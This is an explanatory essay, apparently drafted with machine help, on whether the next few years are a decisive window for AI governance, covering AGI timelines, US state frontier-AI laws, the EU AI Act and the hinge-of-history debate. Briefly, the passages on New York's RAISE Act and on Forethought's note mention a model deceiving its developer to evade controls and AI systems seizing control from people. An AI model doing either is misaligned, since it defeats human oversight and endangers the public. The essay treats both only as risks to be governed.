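# Are the next few years a decisive window for AI governance? The argument from timelines and its use of AI companies' forecasts

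## Background: AGI, timelines and the state of AI governance

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people can. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will exist. AI governance is the body of commitments, laws, regulators and treaties that constrain how people build and use AI. Many people in AI and in government now argue that rules and institutions set up before AGI arrives will matter far more than anything done afterwards, and that only a few years remain. The dates they use often come from the companies building the systems, and depend a good deal on what each speaker means by AGI.

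### What AGI means

The definition above is close to the one in the founding charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It has an obvious soft spot, which is that nobody has fixed which tasks count or how many make up "most". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list eight definitions in current use. (Language models drafted most of that report, which the research organisation RAND published, and its human authors directed the work and checked the facts.)

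Some of the definitions differ only in the level of human skill they use for comparison. One compares AI with a typical worker in most professions, and another with the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) falls between the two and plans for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", which it uses for systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

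Other definitions measure different things. One group of researchers adapted the tests psychologists use for human intelligence and scored AI on ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception. They put OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27 percent of the way to AGI and GPT-5, released in 2025, at 57 percent, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, and means AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could meet one definition and fail another. For example, it might do most paid office work very well but never set a goal of its own.

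The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades, so a date is hard to interpret without the question that was asked. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Sarma and colleagues offer two explanations for the 69-year gap: the second target includes economic deployment as well as capability, and survey answers depend heavily on the wording of the question.

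These discussions give special attention to automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI: writing the code, designing and running the experiments, and producing training data. Some forecasters treat full automation of that work as the key threshold, regardless of the system's other abilities, because it could speed up all later progress. Shah and colleagues consider a feedback loop plausible, in which automated research produces more and better AI systems that then do more research. If that happened, they write, people would have "very little calendar time in which to notice and react".

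### Three events that share one name

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI, "When will AGI arrive?" could refer to any of three events, which Sarma and colleagues call capability, deployment and transformation. Capability comes first, when a system that can do the work exists, probably inside the company that built it and perhaps without outsiders knowing. Deployment comes next, when businesses and the public use the system widely. Transformation comes last, when its effects become large enough to measure in productivity, job markets or the balance of power between states.

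The gaps between these events can be long. American manufacturing began adopting electric power two to four decades before productivity gains appeared across the sector. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, though signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory around a new power source. Very capable AI might also shorten the gaps by helping with its own rollout. The electricity example therefore shows that a delay is possible, but it is a poor guide to how long the delay would be for AI.

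Much apparent disagreement about timelines comes from forecasting different events. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Their forecasts also matter for different policies. A model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous as soon as it exists, so the timing of security rules has to depend on capabilities, while retraining programmes can wait for signs of change in the labour market. In RAND's 2024 wargames, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

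### What a timeline claims

A careful AGI timeline is a curve rather than a single date. For each year, it gives the probability that AGI will exist by then. For example, a forecaster might put that probability at 10 percent by 2028, 25 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2036 and 80 percent by 2060, leaving the remaining 20 percent for later dates and for "never".

The median of this forecast is 2036, the year in which the curve reaches one half. But the same person can truthfully say that AGI could come "as early as 2028" or that it's "plausible by 2030", so a headline writer could report the same forecast in three different ways.

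People who say AGI could arrive "as early as" a given year mean that there is some chance worth mentioning of it arriving by then, and they rarely mean a specific probability. "We expect AGI by 2030" is a much stronger claim. It puts the probability of AGI by 2030 above one half, and in ordinary speech well above it. However, people sometimes say "expect" when they mean the single most likely year. In a probability distribution with a long tail of late dates, that year usually comes before the median, so a forecaster can name 2031 as the most likely year and still think AGI will probably come later.

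These claims also differ in how much a missed date counts against them. If 2028 ends without AGI, "we expect it by 2028" will have been wrong, but "as early as 2028" will not, since it meant only that AGI was possible by then. A median of 2028 gives even odds that AGI arrives by then, so one miss is weak evidence against the forecast, though repeated misses would be stronger evidence.

In the Google DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues say they are "highly uncertain" about timelines but find it "plausible" that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030. They give no median, and it would be a mistake to report the paper as a prediction of AGI by 2030. They use the date as a reason to prefer safety measures that engineers can apply quickly to today's systems, and even a 15 percent chance of powerful AI by then might justify that preference.

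### The frontier labs and their models

The companies that train the most capable models are called frontier labs. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. As of December 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take such a person a day or more. They work as agents, carrying out long series of steps without a person directing each one. AI research is also partly automated. OpenAI described a model it released in February 2026 as "instrumental in creating itself", and AI now writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research. This still falls short of the threshold Sarma and colleagues describe,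 at which AI does all or nearly all of the work.

### What governance exists at the end of 2026

The oldest AI governance measures are voluntary company policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework date from 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from 2024. All three work in roughly the same way. The company names dangerous capabilities (such as help with biological weapons), tests its models for them, and promises stronger safeguards once a model crosses a stated threshold, whether or not the model meets any definition of AGI.

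Three American states have since based laws on these documents. California was the first, on its second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, in 2024 and then convened experts to draw up a policy framework, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) recounts. He signed a successor bill, SB 53, in September 2025. According to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), large developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Employees who report safety violations get stronger legal protection. The law took effect in January 2026, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes.

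New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do about the risk. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people, or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve one of a few causes, including expert-level help with weapons and a model evading its developer's control.

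The company chooses its own thresholds, but the state can fine it for breaking its own framework, making false statements or failing to file required reports. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger sum is 0.6 percent of the minimum revenue that makes a company subject to these duties. The act also covers models at the first of the three stages, before public release, because a large developer must regularly send the state summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments it makes of models in internal use.

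New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows fifteen days. The act defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it results in death or injury. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York has already opened registration, and on 17 November the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

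Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, repeats most of New York's definitions almost word for word. Its one substantial addition is that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from tying the auditor's pay to the result and requires it to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company has met the act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, but doesn't certify that a model is safe.

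None of the three state laws limits how capable a model may be. The New York and Illinois laws both use computing power to decide which models they cover. Sarma and colleagues call such thresholds easy to administer but crude, because the amount of computation doesn't determine how capable a model is and a developer can aim to stay just under the threshold.

There is no federal equivalent so far. When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Springfield Business Journal reported. The White House has instead told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, through an executive order in December 2025.

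The European Union's AI Act is much broader. It covers AI in general, with stricter rules where the risk of harm is greater, and bans a few uses outright. Companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind the frontier labs make, must document them and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, which the act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, they must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Separate rules cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, whoever made the underlying model.

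The EU has delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) dates the law's entry into force to 27 July 2026. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new start dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties on general-purpose models were not delayed. They have applied since August 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2026.

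The dates below come from the two state acts, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and, for the Illinois whistleblower rules, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's is the one given above.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | EU: bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | EU: duties on providers of general-purpose models |
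| January 2026 | California: SB 53 |
| 2 August 2026 | EU: enforcement of the general-purpose rules; transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | EU: bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 1 January 2027 | New York: RAISE Act. Illinois: disclosure statements and whistleblower rules of SB 315 |
| 2 December 2027 | EU: rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
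| 1 January 2028 | Illinois: safety frameworks and independent audits |
| 2 August 2028 | EU: rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Treaties are the least developed part of AI governance. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. States that join commit to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the convention does not limit how capable a system may be.

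## The argument for a decisive window, and what "decisive" means

The case for adding to these rules quickly has four premises:

1. AI systems at the level of AGI may well arrive within a few years.
2. Once such systems exist, governments and other institutions will lose much of their power to shape what happens.
3. Choices that people make before then will persist.
4. People can identify good choices now and get them adopted.

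If all four hold, the next few years are decisive. People who warn of a closing window rarely spell out all four. They tend to say most about the date and the measures they favour, and least about why institutions would lose their power.

### Who asserts what

In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain and says it is "probably only a few short years away". He writes that people "must use this precious window before AGI arrives" and that what they do now "will determine how the next phase of civilisation unfolds". He proposes an American standards body, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most capable models. Labs would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model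 would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis hoped to have the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

He is vaguer about why the window would close. He told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models that no government controls could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities. That could close the window, because no regulator can recall a model that anyone can download. But it applies only to openly released models, not to AGI in general, and his own plan depends on institutions keeping a good deal of power as AGI gets closer. The standards body he proposes would revise its tests perhaps every quarter and could later coordinate a slowdown among the labs, which would make little sense if nobody could enforce its decisions by then.

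In *Before AGI arrives*, a policy brief for the European University Institute, Vladimir Sucha (2025) gives democracies a "critical three- to five-year window (2025-2030)" and proposes a programme for it that includes €5 billion a year in public investment. Failure to act, Sucha writes, risks "permanent democratic disempowerment, entrenched power asymmetries, and irreversible safety risks". These are all lasting effects of failure, but the argument also needs to address whether success would last. A 2027 law against concentrated power, for example, would do little if a company or government with AGI could ignore it in 2031.

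The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* depends much less on the date. The think tank expects rapid change "regardless of specific AI capabilities assumed", because it believes that today's systems, once widely deployed, are enough to transform labour markets and shift political power. It describes the window as "rapidly narrowing" and calls for immediate action, yet it also warns that the EU's AI Act may be premature and could commit institutions to the wrong path. It expected the act to be difficult to amend, but the EU has since amended it. Two of the piece's four authors also worked on a RAND report, Negele, Juijn and colleagues' *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (2025), which finds it plausible that AGI could emerge "between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier". Counting from the end of 2026, the 2030 to 2040 range allows for a window of four to fourteen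 years.

Miles Brundage was the earliest and most confident of these writers. In December 2024, shortly after leaving a policy job at OpenAI, he posted *Time's Up for AI Policy*. He wrote that AI that outperforms people in nearly every cognitive domain was "almost certain to be built and deployed in the next few years", and that policy decisions "made in the next few months" would shape how people governed it. He did not want "10,000 more papers" or more expert commissions. He thought the United States had until the end of 2025 to pass comprehensive AI regulation and hire far more government engineers with security clearance.

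2025 ended without comprehensive federal regulation, and there is still none. This doesn't refute Brundage, who never said that a law passed in 2026 would be useless. But it does show that we can learn little from a deadline unless whoever sets it says what will be different once it passes.

### The last chance, or an unusually good one

When people say the window is closing, they may be making either of two claims, one much stronger than the other. The strong claim is that this is the last chance, because once AGI exists, nothing legislatures, regulators or voters do will make much difference. The weak claim is only that the present is an unusually good chance, and that the same efforts will be harder or achieve less later.

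Sucha's language of permanence fits the strong version, as does Lazar and Pascal's warning in *AGI and Democracy* that if the public does not shape the agenda now, "we may miss the chance to do so at all". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes the weak claim when it says that adjusting policies now "is easier than scrambling after the fact". The Centre for Future Generations is also closer to the weak version, since it says the opportunity "diminishes" rather than ends. Hassabis is hard to place because his rhetoric is strong, but a standards body that starts with voluntary tests and tightens them over time fits the weak version better.

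The difference affects which compromises people should accept. If 2027 really were the last chance, a government might reasonably accept a clumsy law, or a treaty on poor terms, because a flawed rule would be better than having no further say. If 2027 is only a good chance, the flaws matter much more, because waiting two years for a better law may be wiser.

The weak version is also much easier to defend, partly because it's true of nearly everything. It is easier to prepare for a flood or an epidemic than to respond to one, and easier to fund a pension early than late. To show that the next few years are special, someone has to explain how much harder the work will become and why. Rules are simpler to write before an industry grows powerful, but that supports the weak version, and it is easy to treat it as a reason for the urgency of the strong one.

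### A measure of decisiveness

"Decisive" needs a definition that allows for degrees. Take all the choices that people could realistically make at some time *t*, and compare the long-run results of the best and the worst of them:

D(*t*) = V(best feasible choice at *t*) − V(worst feasible choice at *t*)

V is the expected value of the long-run outcome, allowing for what people are likely to do afterwards, including any repairs they make. The present is decisive if D(now) is much larger than D(later). D(later) is close to zero in the strong version of the argument and only smaller than D(now) in the weak version.

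Whether a choice is decisive depends largely on whether it can be repaired later. California gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. One of those deadlines is probably a mistake, but a legislature can correct it in its next session, so the long-run gap between them is small. By contrast, nobody can reverse a decision to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, so the gap between publishing and not publishing stays wide however sensible people become later.

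"Feasible" also needs a careful definition. On any day since the 1950s a nuclear power could have started a war, and if that counted as a feasible choice, D would be enormous every year and useless as a measure. Historians who ask what might have happened face the same problem, and Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, recommend counting only options that were available at the time and that the people in charge seriously considered and narrowly rejected. California's SB 1047 passes that test because the legislature approved it and only the governor's veto stopped it.

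Each premise bears on a different part of this definition. The gap is wide now if choices persist, and it will be narrow later if institutions lose their power. The premise that people can identify good measures and get them adopted determines which choices to compare. The definition doesn't include AGI's arrival date. That date matters only if AGI is what narrows the gap, in which case it sets when "later" begins.

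### Urgency, policy windows and critical junctures

A decision is urgent when delaying it would do harm. A city that must renew its bus contract by Friday has an urgent decision, but if the contract runs for a year, the choice will have very little effect on the city's long-run future. Brundage's list of milestones for early 2025, which included the first acts of a new Congress and an EU code of practice, showed that several decisions were urgent. Whether any was decisive depended on how easily people could revise the results.

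In political science, John Kingdon used the word "window" in 1984 for a moment when a measure can pass. In the summary by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, Kingdon divides policymaking into three streams (problems, policies and politics), and a policy window is an often brief chance to join them. Someone has to have a proposal ready when attention turns to the problem and politicians are willing to act. Hudson, in *Policy Windows*, repeats Kingdon's comparison with a space launch, where a crew that misses the moment has to wait until the alignment is right again.

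AI policy had a moment like this in June 2026. Axios reported that the Trump administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". He had already spent months briefing the administration, the heads of other labs and European officials on his standards body, so he had a plan to offer when the problem became obvious. He says the administration was receptive, though it had favoured light regulation.

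A policy window can open for a measure that matters little. Commons Library, a collection of material for campaigners, describes it as a chance for advocates "to push their pet solutions", and a pet solution may be trivial, or the next government may repeal it. Policy windows also reopen, which a decisive window on the strong version cannot do. They may open as AI becomes more dangerous. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that serious international cooperation might become feasible only after incidents bad enough to force political leaders to act. If that is right, a treaty may be easiest to pass after the time when it would do the most good.

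A critical juncture is closer to what people mean by a decisive window. Capoccia and Kelemen define critical junctures as relatively short periods in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect some outcome. During these periods, economic, cultural and organisational constraints loosen, leaders have more options, and their choices set off a process that narrows their successors' options. The period has to be short compared with that process, so ten years can be a juncture for an outcome a century later but not for one the following year.

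Capoccia and Kelemen also offer a formula for how critical a juncture was. It multiplies two terms:

(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is how long the juncture lasted, and T₁ is the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome. The score rises when choices in a short period greatly increase the chance of something that happens much later. A decision that raises a probability from 0.1 to 0.6 scores about 0.33 on the first term, while one that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores about 0.05. Capoccia and Kelemen intend the formula as an aid to thinking and don't expect historians to calculate scores.

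Their concept differs from decisiveness in one important way: it concerns whether choices change the outcome, not whether they improve it. Their discussion of traffic illustrates the difference. Paris adopted a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe, where it has lasted for two centuries. But keeping left would have worked about as well, so the options differed very little in value and the choice was hardly decisive.

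Capoccia and Kelemen warn that a period can be critical for one institution and ordinary for another, even in the same country. So the claim that 2027 is decisive for "AI governance" isn't very meaningful, because the term covers state reporting rules, the security of model weights and treaties between great powers. Someone who makes the claim should say which of these they mean.

They also exclude slow causes. If power drifts steadily from governments to AI companies over twenty years, the drift may eventually reach a tipping point, but no short period stands out as the time when choices mattered most. A window that narrows a little every year is a reason for steady work on governance, but it gives less support to the claim that the next three years are unlike all the others.

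### Two imagined worlds

Suppose long-run outcomes are scored from 0 to 100, AGI arrives in 2028, and legislatures can easily revise their rules afterwards. The best rules that anyone could adopt in 2027 lead to an expected score of 72 and the worst to 68, a gap of only 4 points, because later legislators would correct most of the mistakes. By 2030, AGI is in use, people understand it better, and legislators face the serious decisions. Their choices then could lead to expected scores from 50 to 90, a gap of 40 points.

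Now suppose that AGI doesn't arrive until 2045, but that in 2027 the major powers sign a treaty on AI that nobody can ever undo. The best version of the treaty leads to a score of 80 and the worst to 30. After that, people can move the score by only 5 points, whichever version is signed.

The year 2027 is decisive only in the world with the treaty, even though AGI is eighteen years away in that world. A near date for AGI is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a decisive window.

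The treaty example assumes that the powers will sign something in 2027 and that only its content is undecided. If they could just as well wait until 2035, the gap would still be wide then, and because nobody could undo the treaty, they would have reason to postpone it until they knew more.

People who talk about a closing window usually have a different scenario in mind, in which AGI arrives in 2028 and institutions lose their power when it does. If AGI came in 2045 instead, and nothing else locked in the outcome sooner, legislators in 2035 would have as much influence as legislators in 2027, and the next few years would not be special. So this form of the argument needs an early date, but only because it assumes that AGI closes the window. That assumption needs separate support, because a forecast of when AGI will arrive can't show that institutions will lose their power when it does.

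Some people who work on AI risk have tried to estimate how their influence varies with when advanced AI arrives. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It separately considers work to lower the risk that AI systems seize control from people and work to make the future better if they don't. The benefit of work on takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be if people kept control. Forethought estimates that such a future would be 30 to 50 percent better with automation in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because an early arrival makes extreme concentration of power more likely. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to one and a half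 points in the 2027 scenario.

Forethought thinks that researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that standard, but that funders may not, since it's hard to spend large sums well quickly. For work on improving a future in which people keep control, Forethought favours focusing on timelines of ten years or more.

Forethought calls the piece a rough research note, and its estimates depend on contested judgements, such as how much worse the future would be if China had more influence over it. The note also compares one person's influence across different possible worlds, whereas the decisive-window argument compares earlier and later choices in the same world. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a nearer date for AGI automatically means more influence, because more time before AGI also brings more people, more money and a better understanding of what to do.

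### The hinge of history

A more general objection applies to any claim that one's own time is uniquely important. The philosopher Derek Parfit believed that "we live during the hinge of history", but the philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that this is probably false. He tests the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, in a civilisation with a vast future. He measures the influence of a time by how much expected good a person could do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it for later.

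His main argument is about base rates. Before looking at any evidence, people should treat themselves as random members of the whole population, including people not yet born. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. If civilisation spreads to the stars and a trillion trillion people follow, the chance is one in a million trillion.

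MacAskill's reply is that the hinge claim is "fishy" as well as improbable. Improbability alone doesn't rule a claim out, since any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable and some order always turns up. But if the whole pack is dealt in perfect order, the sensible conclusion is that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, someone who concludes that they live at the most important time ever should suspect their reasoning. Events close at hand look large, and people who want more action on a danger have a motive to believe that the danger is great.

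MacAskill's example is Li Si, a minister in ancient China, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival states at once because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages". The example is mixed evidence that such moments are decisive, since the Qin dynasty collapsed about fifteen years after it unified China, but the ideal of a unified empire lasted about two thousand years.

To raise a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten, the evidence has to favour the claim by a factor of about ten million. By a common convention, a factor of 100 counts as "decisive", and a clinical trial with a barely significant result gives a factor of about 3. MacAskill doubts that the arguments that AI makes this the hinge of history could come anywhere near ten million, because they are informal and concern events that haven't happened.

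He also argues that knowledge is still growing, so people a century from now will probably make better use of a given sum than people today. A well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and regarded slavery as natural, would have done more good by leaving money for people today to spend than by trying to improve the distant future directly. The sum would also grow, multiplying about 17,000 times in two centuries at 5 percent a year.

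Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, answers both arguments. He points out that MacAskill gets his tiny probabilities by assuming that humanity will have a vast future, but many people call this period a hinge precisely because humanity might not survive it. If the future could be short, the correct starting probability is the average of 1/*N* over the possible population sizes *N*, not one divided by the average *N*, and short futures contribute most to that average. If there is a 10 percent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last generation, the chance of being among the million most influential people now alive or still to come is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

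This removes the absurdly small numbers, but not the whole objection. Getting from 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10 still takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 8,500. MacAskill had also explained why he assumed a vast future, in a March 2020 note to his 2019 forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, which preceded the paper. If the hinge views are right and people act wisely, great influence now and an enormous future should both be likely, so he tests the two together.

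On the trend, Mogensen objects that MacAskill never makes clear what counts as spending and what counts as investing. Recruiting altruists is an investment on MacAskill's definition, while changing a society's values through its religious institutions seems to count as spending. Much of governance is similarly hard to classify. A law that sets up an expert regulator uses political influence today but also saves some for whoever runs the agency in twenty years.

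How much of this applies to AI governance depends on which version of the window someone defends. The claim that the next five years will settle the outcome permanently is a hinge claim, and is improbable for the same reasons. It is far more modest to claim that they matter more than any other five of the next fifty. There are ten such periods, so the starting probability is one in ten, and evidence that multiplies the odds by ten would make them roughly even. MacAskill's advice to save for a better moment is also of limited use to a legislature, which can't save its votes for later. And a low probability may be enough to act on. MacAskill himself wrote in 2019 that even a 0.1 percent chance of living at the hinge could justify large investments, given the stakes.

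MacAskill has since moved a long way towards the view he criticised. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on global problems, he said he had been informally comparing predictions that expect broad historical trends to continue with predictions based on the details of what drives a particular change. He thought the detailed approach had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He wished he had kept a more formal score, and he acknowledged that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, don't share many of his current views.

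His more concrete reason is that AI investment is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. That can happen only once, so the next five to ten years should bring unusually fast progress. This is a good reason to think AGI is more likely to arrive in that period than in a typical decade, but it doesn't show that institutions lose their power when AGI arrives.

MacAskill's newer work suggests that many of the biggest choices may come after very capable AI exists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he co-wrote, predicts that AI that speeds up research will bring "consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions, in rapid succession". The main shortage would then be time. MacAskill asked his interviewer to imagine the century since 1925 compressed into ten years, with three months between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima, and a Cuban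 missile crisis that lasts little more than a day. Governments would still have enormous choices to make, and would probably make them badly. That is a reason to prepare governments before AGI arrives, but if MacAskill is right, their decisions will still count after 2027.

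## Whether choices made before AGI would last

The argument's second and third premises are in tension. If governments lose most of their power once AGI exists, they may be unable to enforce the laws they passed beforehand. If they keep enough power to enforce those laws, they can probably amend them too, and then the window hasn't closed. So anyone who believes this is the last chance needs to find early choices that would last even after the institutions behind them had weakened. Publishing a model's weights is one such choice, and training an army's AI systems to refuse illegal orders might be another. But most AI governance so far consists of ordinary statutes, which work only as long as someone enforces them.

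### How a window could close

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, describes several ways a window might close. It responds to the view that people should work only on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend) and leave every other problem to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. For example, there is little point in searching for drug candidates by hand if AI will soon do it much faster. But they think other opportunities will be gone before superintelligence can help.

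One reason early choices might last is that later negotiators often copy earlier rules. Governments are discussing norms for autonomous weapons before any of them has a large army of drones, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think those norms could affect how large such armies become. In 2025 they also expected countries to make major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, a forecast based mostly on correspondence with senior international civil servants. The last significant agreement, the Outer Space Treaty, has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged. They would like a new treaty to require broad international consent for missions beyond the solar system, and they suspect nobody would object, since hardly anyone is thinking about it.

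A rule that is easy to agree on because it affects nobody may also be easy to drop once it affects somebody. The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim territory in space, but for most of the time it has been in force, no country could have used such territory. Its survival is therefore weak evidence of how countries would behave once asteroids were worth mining. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its companies own what they extract in space, which it interprets the treaty as allowing. Precedents probably last best when later negotiators need somewhere to start and have no great stake in the answer, but in a contest over AI-controlled armies they would have a great deal at stake.

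A more mundane problem is that treaties and agencies take years to build, and it isn't obvious that better AI would speed up negotiations between people. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example from the pandemic. Almost a month passed between the trial results for the first American coronavirus vaccine and the advisory meeting on whether to authorise it, even though nearly everyone wanted speed. One possible cause was a rule that the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

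Leadership also changes slowly. Most of the leaders in office when AGI arrives will have been chosen some years earlier, by voters and company boards who may have had other issues in mind. A close election can therefore have lasting effects. Research on American legislators described by LSE (2015) found that narrow winners tend to keep getting re-elected, and that they keep voting much as they did early in their careers.

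The date of AGI matters most directly for this mechanism. If a treaty takes six years to negotiate and ratify, and has to be in force when AGI arrives, work on it should have started in 2024 for AGI in 2030, but can wait until 2039 for AGI in 2045. Missing the deadline would mean some years without a treaty, but wouldn't by itself prevent a later one. How bad the delay is depends on what happens in those years.

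### Bargaining power and speed

The second premise depends mainly on a shift in bargaining power. Even dictators have always relied on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order or change sides, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI systems loyal to one person could do their work. Workers could lose their leverage in a similar way. AI researchers can influence a lab today by threatening to leave, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they form a "union of concerned computer scientists" soon, because most of that influence will disappear once AI can do their jobs.

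The paper also has a small mathematical model of how a modest lead could become a permanent one. Suppose that two countries follow the same path of economic growth and that country A is one unit of time ahead of country B. If output grows exponentially, as *e*ᵗ, then A's economy is always *e* times the size of B's, or about 2.7 times. But if growth itself accelerates, so that output follows *e* raised to the power *t*², the ratio is

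*e*^((*t*+1)² − *t*²) = *e*^(2*t*+1)

This is about 20 when *t* = 1 and about 150 when *t* = 2. A needed only to be ahead when growth took off. The model assumes rather than shows that AI would make a whole economy grow like this.

A government can act on such a lead while it still has more power than the companies and people who might gain it, but it may permanently lose that chance once it doesn't. Governments may also lose the chance to bargain with each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing, before either has superintelligence, that whichever gets it first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might reasonably prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of an enormous total to a 20 percent chance of all of it, because a fifth would pay for almost everything a country could want. A country that had already won would no longer have this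 reason to share.

This is a good example of a window that closes permanently, because once the two countries know who won, they can't go back to not knowing. But something has to make the winner keep its promise. The paper acknowledges that credible commitments of this kind would be very hard to make, and suggests that AI might eventually help, for example by verifying that each side's automated forces will obey the agreement. In that case, the countries couldn't make the bargain until AI could enforce it, and they would no longer want it once they knew who was ahead. The usable period might be short, and it might be much closer to AGI than 2027 is.

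Technology could also advance too fast for legislatures to keep up. The paper compares politics during a century of progress compressed into a decade to politics in a world where technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. If technology were advancing ten times faster, those nine months would contain seven and a half years of change at today's pace.

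Even a slow legislature can delegate decisions to a faster regulator or suspend an activity while it deliberates. Rapid change makes mistakes more likely and gives an advantage to whoever can act without asking permission, often the executive branch or a company. By itself, though, it supports only the weak version of the argument.

### Deliberate entrenchment

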